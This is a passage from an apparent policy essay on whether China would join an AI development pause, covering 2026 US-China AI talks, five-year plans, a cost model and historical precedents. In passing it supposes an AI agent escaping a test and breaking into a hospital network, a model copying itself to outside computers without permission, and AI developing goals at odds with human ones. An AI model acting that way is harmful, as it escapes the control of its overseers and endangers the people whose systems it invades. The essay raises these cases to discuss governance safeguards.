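Asked about the essay on 14 September, Guo, speaking for the government, said that all parties should work together on AI and criticised "vicious competition". In his published remarks, he neither endorsed nor rejected a slowdown. The commerce ministry was blunter. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, points out that the ministry treated an executive's personal essay as though it were White House policy.

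State media gave most of the space to people who doubted Amodei's motives. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance observed that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan, who directs research on robots and other embodied AI at an institute in Shenzhen, argued that once people believe AI will decide national security, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" rather than an ordinary business. Both remarks raise fair concerns about Amodei's interests, but they don't show that he is wrong about the danger, since a company can profit from a warning that is true.

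Ma's objection is the most important for a pause because it doesn't depend on chips. He told Qi that American companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running". He was predicting that they would cheat, so better intentions would not be enough. China and the United States would each need some way to check what the other's laboratories were doing. Zhou Mi, a researcher at an academy under the commerce ministry, was milder in the same article. He blamed American zero-sum thinking for splitting the supply chain, and said major economies had to coordinate because no country could handle AI's problems alone.

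None of these six commentators spoke for a company that trains frontier models, so it is unclear how DeepSeek, Moonshot or Alibaba would respond to a call for a slowdown. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said he wants to build AGI, but that is at best a hint of how his company would respond.

The clearest Chinese rejection was of a slowdown tied to export controls. Ma and Li Yong went further and dismissed the whole idea of a slowdown as insincere, but they have no authority over policy. No Chinese official seems to have said publicly that China would join a pause if the controls were lifted.

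### Washington's own rejection of a moratorium

The American government had not offered China a pause. On 13 September, the day after the essay appeared, President Trump played down calls to slow AI and said that "whoever wins AI, wins". Two days later Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, said that a moratorium would make the United States lose its competitive edge over China and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted the laboratories held accountable for what they built, but also thought it important to stay ahead of China.

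OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported Amodei, so the American split was largely between some of the companies and the government. Qi's article calls this a false conflict because both sides want to preserve American dominance. That is partly right, since Amodei and Trump both openly want to keep the American lead. But they disagree about whether American companies should slow down, which is the question that would matter most to a Chinese negotiator.

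People in both countries cited the other's likely behaviour as a reason to doubt a slowdown. Amodei told CBS News that the hardest problem with his proposal was what to do if China didn't slow down as well. Johnson rejected a moratorium outright because of the same worry. In Beijing, Ma suspected that the Americans planned to keep going.

### The September summit

The two governments had begun to talk about AI before their leaders met. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reports that at trade talks in the United States in September, officials held what the commerce ministry called the first dialogue on AI. It was the first under the trade mechanism, but diplomats from the two countries had already met on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden. That meeting led to no further rounds that year.

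Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced that the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Neither measure limits what a company may train or release. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts saw value in regular working-level contact.

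The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit uses a confusing name for the talks. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said both sides had agreed to use "super intelligence" as the term for AI. Trump prefers this term for AI in general, but researchers normally use "superintelligence" to mean systems far beyond human ability, which Yao and Zhang wanted to prohibit. Xinhua's announcement still used "artificial intelligence".

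The incident channel resembles the hotlines of the Cold War. If an AI agent escaped from a test in one country and broke into a hospital network in the other, the second government might mistake this for an attack. A quick warning could prevent retaliation and help engineers stop the agent. The channel would work only if officials knew when to use it, and Berkowitz notes that the governments hadn't said which incidents would qualify or what they would tell each other. In mid-November they still had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

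China's foreign ministry was positive about the talks. On 28 September Guo said that China was willing to continue the government dialogue, and that the United Nations should have the central role in governing AI, as Xinhua reported. A fuller account of what Chinese negotiators wanted came from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV. In Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, people on the Chinese negotiating side explain that time had been very short in September and that they had left specific questions for November. The article lists three directions for the talks:

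- Common categories and levels of risk, including a definition of "major risk" and of a serious loss of control.
- Rules for reporting incidents, with deadlines, the information to share, and consequences for a government that doesn't report.
- A wider framework in which China takes full part and more countries have a say.

The first two closely follow the safety proposals in China's 2025 action plan, so they predate the summit. They would also help prepare for a pause. Two governments can't agree to stop training when a model becomes too dangerous unless they agree on what counts as too dangerous, and records of past incidents would help them decide. But the article proposes no limit on training. It reports that people in both countries had become more optimistic about cooperation over the previous few months. This is some evidence of improvement, though state media have reason to sound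 hopeful after a successful visit by Xi.

### Did the November round take place?

There is no clear public record of a separate November round. On 10 November Bessent said that Trump and Xi's next meeting, at the APEC summit in Shenzhen, would "advance" the new dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and keeping them under human control, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). According to the same article, Trump had been reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Officials may have treated the Shenzhen meeting as part of the dialogue, held a round without announcing it, or postponed it.

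On 16 November, at the start of the week of the meeting, the Commerce Department announced the new rule on chips in overseas data centres. The United States had also just signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine other countries. Asked about the agreement that day, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that nobody should draw ideological lines in AI or form closed, exclusive circles, China News Service reported. Her words closely follow Xi's 2023 initiative.

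Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, their third meeting of the year. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, describes warm gestures and an unresolved dispute over chips. Xi asked for closer coordination against AI's security risks and said the technology must always remain under human control (Xiong, 2026, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*). At the same summit, Trump opposed global rules on AI, saying regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews, 2026, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) also presents the two leaders as taking different approaches.

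The most specific result concerned military AI. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent says Trump and Xi agreed that AI should not take major military action without a person involved. This appears to be broader than the November 2024 agreement between Xi and Biden that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. It would govern how armies use AI but would not restrict the development of stronger models. Xiong's account includes Xi's general remark about human control but not the military agreement, and neither article describes a way to check compliance.

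BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) makes the larger claim that the leaders agreed to set up minimum guardrails for AI safety. This may be another description of the military understanding and the incident channel. Xiong and AsiaOne mention no such agreement, so it is safer not to count it as a separate result. Bessent said that competition would continue and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

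### Hong Kong, 2 December

On 2 December, the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, Tsinghua University and the National University of Singapore held a forum in Hong Kong on cooperation in governing AI. Gao Wen, founding director of Peng Cheng Laboratory, a state-backed research institute in Shenzhen, said "Development is paramount" in Hong Kong the same day. Xinhua's account of the forum doesn't mention him, so he may have spoken at another event.

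Gao's view matters more than an ordinary professor's because he gave the lecture at the Political Bureau's 2018 study session on AI. His words recall Deng Xiaoping's 1992 saying that development is the "hard truth", which officials have quoted ever since to settle arguments about priorities. Someone who puts development first would presumably need a very good reason to accept a pause. But Gao was stating a priority, not answering a particular proposal, and he is an adviser, not a minister.

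At the university forum, Harry Shum, a former Microsoft executive who chairs the Hong Kong university's council, said that the question about AI had shifted from what it can do to what it should do, and that governments needed to turn broad principles into clear laws, duties and working standards. Yang Bin of Tsinghua talked about ethics in AI education, and Hong Kong's justice secretary, Paul Lam, wanted rules that balance innovation with the public interest. Shum's emphasis differed from Gao's, but his remarks do not amount to dissent, since more detailed rules are also a goal of Chapter 14 of the plan. None of the speakers in Xinhua's account called for a slowdown. Zeng, Zhang and Yao remain the clearest examples of Chinese experts who have publicly supported one.

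## Whether the plans make Chinese agreement to a pause less likely

The Chinese government has neither joined a pause nor publicly ruled one out in all circumstances. The five-year plans may partly explain its reluctance. Officials may also have reasons that would apply without any plan, such as fear of falling further behind or a belief that the Americans would cheat. The distinction matters to anyone who wants a pause, because China can change its own plans but can't remove a rival's lead or ensure that the rival keeps its word.

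### How the plans could stand in the way

A pause would need support inside the government, and the plans give few officials a reason to offer it. Under Chapter 61 of the Outline, in EUCLERA's translation, every region and ministry must cover its progress on the plan's tasks in its work reports to the Party Central Committee. MIIT will have to report on chips and computing, the NDRC on AI+, and the city of Beijing on the "commanding heights" of AI it has promised to seize. None of them would look better for having slowed AI down. The CAC might, but its staff mostly check the content of models' outputs.

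These reports may also affect what the leaders believe. If most of the bodies that advise Xi on AI are responsible for expanding it, he will probably hear more about its benefits than its dangers.

The state has also given many organisations a financial stake in continued AI development. State-owned banks are among the investors in the Big Fund's third phase, which needs customers for Chinese chips until about 2039. Developers would need fewer chips if they stopped training larger models. City governments own part of Zhipu. Triolo, in the DigiChina forum, lists the chip designers Biren and Moore Threads and the model developers Zhipu and MiniMax among companies that had recently sold shares to the public, so ordinary investors would also lose money in a pause.

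Coal is an example of how such interests can hold back even a strong government. Jeremy Wallace, a China scholar at Johns Hopkins University, says in the same forum that Chinese factories can make about 1,000 gigawatts of solar panels a year, yet the 15th plan does little to replace coal. He isn't sure why, but notes that laying off miners and shutting companies that pay local taxes is politically hard even without elections. AI developers employ far fewer people than coal mines, so coal is more comparable to the data centres and chip factories that cities have paid for.

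Xi has also publicly committed himself to the plan. He led the group that drafted the Proposal, and the Outline promises China a "leading or co-leading position globally in more fields" by 2030. If he agreed to a pause while American companies were ahead, he would have to explain to the Party why the promise no longer held.

For many Chinese readers, the most persuasive objection to a pause is probably that it would keep China dependent on American technology. The best models and the designs of the best chips are now American. The Ideas Letter's *The People's Republic of Techno-Optimists* connects Chinese enthusiasm for AI with the memory of how slowly China industrialised in the nineteenth century, when foreign powers defeated it in the Opium Wars. Commerce Secretary Lutnick revived that memory when he argued for selling chips to China so that its programmers would become "addicted" to American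 technology. Someone who sees AI this way could easily interpret a pause as a promise to stay behind the United States.

That conclusion depends on what the pause covers. A halt to training stronger models would not stop SMIC from improving its factories or Huawei from making more chips, so China's compute gap might be smaller after a three-year pause than before it. Without a pause, the Americans could use their larger supply of chips to pull further ahead, so the country that is behind can gain from a pause. The dependence argument is strongest if Chinese leaders expect to catch up soon anyway, or if the Americans insist on tightening chip controls at the same time, as Amodei does.

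### Why they may matter less than they seem to

China could stop training larger models and still meet all 20 headline targets, because none of them measures AI, and the innovation targets are only indicative. Local officials would still be under some pressure to develop AI, since their promotions depend on more than the binding targets, but the leadership would not have to announce a failure.

The plan's text also wouldn't constrain China's leaders for long, and it binds Xi much less tightly than it binds ministries and provinces. The leaders could amend the plan within months, but they probably wouldn't need to, since a ministry can "explore" general AI slowly. Any amendment needs the agreement of the Party leadership, who would already have decided on the pause.

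Existing models are strong enough for most of the work that planners want from AI, such as checking parts in factories and helping clinics read scans. Some influential people in China would welcome a slower pace. *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism* (Fu, 2025) describes a growing number of doubters in the media, universities and policy circles, who worry about hype, jobs, safety and wasteful local government spending. They still voice these doubts despite official enthusiasm for AI, though they are not campaigning for a pause.

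But better use of AI is hard to separate completely from better models. Agents that fail halfway through a long task are little use to a company, and a stronger model might fix that. Developers also raise money by promising that the next model will do more. A pause would therefore hinder AI+ somewhat, though much less than it would hinder a programme to build AGI.

The central leadership can also act quickly. Angela Zhang argues in the DigiChina forum that when leaders decide a sector is strategic, China's hierarchical system can align laws, approvals and local trials faster than a democracy can. She was writing about speeding technology up, but the same hierarchy could slow it down. She also notes the plan's support for "trigger-based regulation", in which officials let a technology develop and step in when a concrete risk appears. That approach could produce a fast halt after a serious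 accident, but it is poorly suited to irreversible harm, because officials would have to halt development before the harm occurred.

The timing of China's official anger is some evidence that the plan has not made a slowdown unthinkable. Sheehan and Zhuang (2026), in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, recount how Altman, Anthropic executives and more than a thousand employees of AI companies all said over the summer that safety might require going slower. Chinese media covered this, but the government did not respond until September, when Amodei combined the idea with tighter chip controls and a warning about the Chinese Communist Party. Sheehan and Zhuang find that the official replies were mostly about how Americans talk about China and barely touched on slowing down. Some influential members of China's AI policy community told them that they were increasingly worried about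 frontier risks and interested in slowing development as one response. The government's earlier silence does not amount to approval, since officials may have thought the summer statements unimportant.

### A worked decision

A simple rule helps to separate the plan's effect from the others. A state joins a pause if:

harm avoided > gains forgone + domestic cost of changing policy + (chance of cheating × loss if the other side cheats)

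How much harm Chinese leaders expect a pause to prevent depends on how dangerous they believe AI is. The gains they would give up include economic growth, military advantage and any hope of catching up. The plan most directly affects the problems a pause could cause at home, which are anger in the provinces, falling share prices and embarrassment.

Suppose the domestic loss from agreeing to a pause is 5 points without a plan, because some companies and cities would complain anyway, and 15 points with one. Suppose also that China would lose 100 points if the United States cheated. These numbers are all invented.

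| | Harm avoided | Gains forgone | Chance of cheating | Total cost without the plan | Total cost with the plan | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 60 | 30 | 20% | 55 | 65 | Joins only without the plan |
| More to gain by continuing | 60 | 50 | 20% | 75 | 85 | Refuses either way |
| Deep distrust | 60 | 30 | 50% | 85 | 95 | Refuses either way |
| Greater danger | 100 | 30 | 20% | 55 | 65 | Joins either way |

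In the first row, the plan decides the outcome, which it can do only when the leaders would have joined without it by a margin smaller than the 10 points it adds. In the second row, China refuses because its leaders think they can catch up or overtake by continuing. In the third, it refuses because of distrust. Abolishing the plan would not change either refusal.

The plan can still make agreement less likely when nobody knows how close the decision is. Suppose an outsider thinks the harm Chinese leaders believe a pause would avoid is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. In the starting case, the plan lowers the chance that China joins from 45 to 35 percent. With deep distrust, it lowers the chance from 15 to 5 percent. Reducing the chance of cheating from 50 to 20 percent would lower the total cost by 30 points, three times as much as removing the plan would.

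The plan may also reduce the gains forgone, which would make agreement more likely. If its emphasis on practical use convinced leaders that they could get most of AI's benefits from existing models, the gains forgone in the starting case might fall from 30 to 18. The total with the plan would then be 53, slightly less than the 55 without it. But a plan that persuaded leaders they were about to win would raise the gains forgone.

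The limited evidence suggests that Chinese leaders increasingly fear harm from AI, though not always the harm that worries supporters of a pause. *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China* (Thorbecke, 2026) describes a September essay by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security. Chen put social instability first, caused for instance by deepfakes and influence operations, then cyber threats, and did not mention human extinction. Better content controls would do more to reduce social instability than a halt to training would. In November, an article in *Qiushi*, the Party's theoretical journal, went further and warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Sheehan considers this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese publication. Some readers took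 the article as the journal's own view, but it did not call for slowing down.

The evidence of distrust is clearer. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is restrained too. Ma Jihua's prediction to Qi that no company would really slow down suggests there is little of that confidence in Beijing. The new American limits on renting chips to Chinese companies, which came only days before Trump and Xi met (Business Standard, *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*, 2026), are unlikely to have built trust.

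### Three times China stopped something

China has halted or sharply restricted things it once encouraged. Three cases come closest to the question of a pause.

| | Internet platforms, 2020–22 | Cryptocurrency mining, 2021 | Nuclear tests, 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the state had favoured | Online business, under the 13th plan's "Internet Plus" | Blockchain, in the 14th plan; local governments gave miners cheap power | Nuclear weapons, since the 1950s |
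| What it stopped | Some listings, monopoly practices and for-profit school tutoring | All mining | Test explosions |
| Main reasons | Financial risk, market power, control of data | Financial risk, electricity use | Finished its tests; outside pressure; rivals had stopped |
| Did it stop alone? | Yes | Yes | No, it was the last of five nuclear powers |
| Its position | Strong at home, few foreign rivals there | World's largest miner | Far behind the United States and Russia |

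#### Internet platforms

The campaign against the platforms shows that Xi can impose enormous losses on people with money and connections. Regulators stopped Ant Group's listing in November 2020, two days before it was due to raise more than $34 billion. In July 2021 they removed the ride-hailing company Didi from app stores, days after it listed in New York, and barred tutoring companies from teaching school subjects for profit. Investors in Chinese technology lost more than a trillion dollars. Regulators acted even though some of these companies had grown under "Internet Plus", a programme in the 13th plan.

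But the leadership was not giving a foreign rival an advantage, because censorship kept most American internet companies out of China. Officials also hoped that money and engineers would go into chips and other hardware. A pause would require the leadership to restrain one of the technologies it was then trying to promote.

Singer and Sheehan find that China's AI policy has swung between control and growth according to how its leaders saw the country's technological position and economy. Regulators were strict during the campaign, when many in the Party thought China had nearly caught up in AI, and became more lenient after ChatGPT showed that it hadn't. China's view of its own position can explain this change, but the 14th plan can't, because it was in force for most of the strict period and for the lenient one that followed.

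#### Cryptocurrency mining

Bitcoin miners use a great deal of power to run computers that compete to solve mathematical puzzles for new coins. China had about three quarters of the world's Bitcoin mining in 2019 and still had almost half in April 2021. That May, a State Council committee promised a crackdown, and within weeks the main mining provinces had ordered mines to close. Local governments that had invited the miners lost the business.

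In this case the planning system made it easier to stop cryptocurrency mining. Inner Mongolia had announced in March 2021 that it would close its mines after missing its energy-saving targets, which gave officials there a binding reason to shut a profitable industry. If the leadership ever accepted a pause on AI, it could likewise make a named ministry responsible for it, and the system that now rewards building AI would help to enforce the pause.

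China stopped Bitcoin mining when it was the world's largest miner, even though other countries did not stop. But its leaders did not think Bitcoin contributed to national power, so they saw no loss in Americans mining more of it, and few of them would say the same about Americans advancing in AI.

Some miners also evaded the ban. Cambridge University researchers estimated that about a fifth of the world's Bitcoin mining was again in China by early 2022, mostly in secret. Miners could hide because their machines work in small groups. A large training run is harder to hide, since it needs tens of thousands of chips in one place or in closely connected sites, with cooling equipment that satellites can photograph.

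#### Nuclear tests

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is the closest precedent for an AI pause, because China accepted a limit on a technology it considered vital while it was far behind the United States. China had carried out about 45 nuclear tests, and the United States more than 1,000. China held its last announced test on 29 July 1996, began a moratorium the next day and signed the treaty that September.

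China waited for the other major nuclear powers to stop testing first. The Soviet Union last tested in 1990, Britain in 1991, the United States in 1992 and France in January 1996. China kept testing while it negotiated a test ban, and stopped only after finishing a series of tests that helped it design smaller warheads. Opposition to testing, including from developing countries whose support China wanted, gave it more reason to stop.

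China had responded very differently in 1963, when the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to ban all nuclear tests except those underground. Beijing condemned that treaty as an attempt to keep a nuclear monopoly, and tested its first bomb the following year. China gave nuclear weapons high priority in both periods, but by 1996 it had enough of them to deter an attack, so a freeze no longer left it vulnerable to the other nuclear powers.

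China's objections in 2026 to an AI slowdown sound much more like those of 1963. Nobody knows how much AI would be enough. A few hundred warheads can deter a country with thousands, but a slightly better AI model might give a lasting advantage in science or war, or almost none. Chinese leaders would find a freeze easier to accept if they thought today's models met the country's needs.

An AI pause would also be harder to verify than a nuclear test ban. Earthquake sensors around the world can detect all but very small nuclear explosions, though American officials have still accused China of secret small tests since 1996, which China denies. A satellite can find a large data centre, but it can't show whether the chips are training a new model or answering users' questions. Inspectors would need some access to the chips or their records.

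In these cases, China never stopped work on a technology its leaders considered essential while it was behind and other countries continued. The test ban suggests that China's leaders might accept a limit on such a technology if the leading countries also stopped and China already had what it needed. Earlier plans made little difference in any of the three cases.

### The United States refuses without a five-year plan

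American leaders have no five-year plan to protect, yet Trump has rejected limits on AI more bluntly than Xi has. In September he wrote that the only guardrail the country needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", as quoted in *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026). In Shenzhen he said his government opposed "anything to control and stifle" superintelligence, his name for AI, though he acknowledged that the technology had some "bad elements", according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026).

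A government without a planning system can also refuse a pause. Fear of losing to a rival is reason enough, and American investors have at least as much money at stake as Chinese banks. This weakens the claim that the plans explain China's position, but does not refute it, because two governments can refuse for different reasons. The United States also has an AI Action Plan, with aims similar to those of China's plan. However, the American plan does not link its tasks to the careers of officials across the country, and that link might be the part of the Chinese system that matters most.

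China's behaviour over time is weak evidence that giving AI more space in a plan does not make China less willing to cooperate. The 14th plan hardly mentioned AI. In 2023, while it was in force, China signed the Bletchley Declaration but accepted no limit on development. The new plan gives AI far more space, and six months after it passed, China agreed to regular talks on AI risk and a channel for reporting incidents. The evidence is weak because models also became much more dangerous in those years, which could explain the change, and because China might have agreed to more without the new plan.

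The plans may do more to prevent a pause through their effect on Washington. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* dates American fears of losing an AI race to 2017, when China published its goal of leading the world by 2030 and American technology and defence circles immediately noticed. A pause needs both governments, so a plan that convinces Americans that China will never slow down can help block one even if Chinese leaders are willing. American restrictions then give Beijing more reason to distrust any proposal from Washington. Nobody has measured this effect, and American companies that wanted less regulation had reason to exaggerate the threat. But the effect on Washington is at least as plausible as the effect on Chinese officials' careers, and different wording in the next plan could reduce it.

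### Narrower agreements

Much of this reluctance applies only to a full pause. An agreement to report serious AI incidents would require each side to give up little besides some secrecy. On the scale used above, it might avoid 8 points of harm, with a loss of 1 point in forgone gains and 1 point at home. If there were a 50 percent chance that the other side would hide an incident, causing a loss of 4 points, the expected loss would rise by 2, to a total of 4. That is well below the 8 points of harm avoided, so two governments that deeply distrust each other could still sign.

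The plan would do little to make Chinese agreement to a pause less likely. Chapter 14 already asks officials to manage AI risks, so a ministry that set up incident reports or shared testing methods could count the work as progress. Gao Wen's position also leaves room for this work, because he wanted regulation that makes AI systems trustworthy, which requires testing them. However, Faisal (2026), in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*, reports that Gao said "Development is paramount" on a panel at the Hong Kong forum and that he opposed restrictions made "simply because of one concern or another".

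The understanding on military AI is another example of a narrow deal. Bessent said it had "nothing to do with competition", as quoted in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026). The two leaders could agree partly because the promise puts so little burden on them. Neither government has to train fewer models or give up a lead, and the promise is very hard to check, since an outsider can't easily tell whether a person really made a decision or just approved what the computer proposed.

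Limits on particular capabilities are closer to a pause. The Chinese and Western scientists who met in Beijing in 2024 said that no AI system should improve itself without explicit human approval. Self-improving AI is not among the plan's goals, but some companies want it. jacquesthibs reports that Zhipu hopes to make its next model "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist has called AI that improves AI "a very plain idea". A strict ban would interfere with what these companies and their American rivals expect to be a route to faster progress. It would therefore face most of the same objections as a pause, and the companies' ambitions would be a bigger obstacle than the plan.

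A conditional pause falls between the two. Wagman proposes that the governments agree on shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. For example, both might agree to stop training larger models if a model in either country copies itself to outside computers without permission. Neither side would give up anything before then, and afterwards both would probably expect more harm from continuing. The proposal resembles the trigger-based regulation in China's plan, so officials would not have to defend an unfamiliar idea.

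The side that is ahead may deny that the warning sign has appeared, or avoid running the test that would reveal it. The governments would have to agree in advance on who does the testing and what counts as evidence. The common definition of "major risk" that Chinese negotiators have asked for would help settle what counts as evidence, but not who does the testing.
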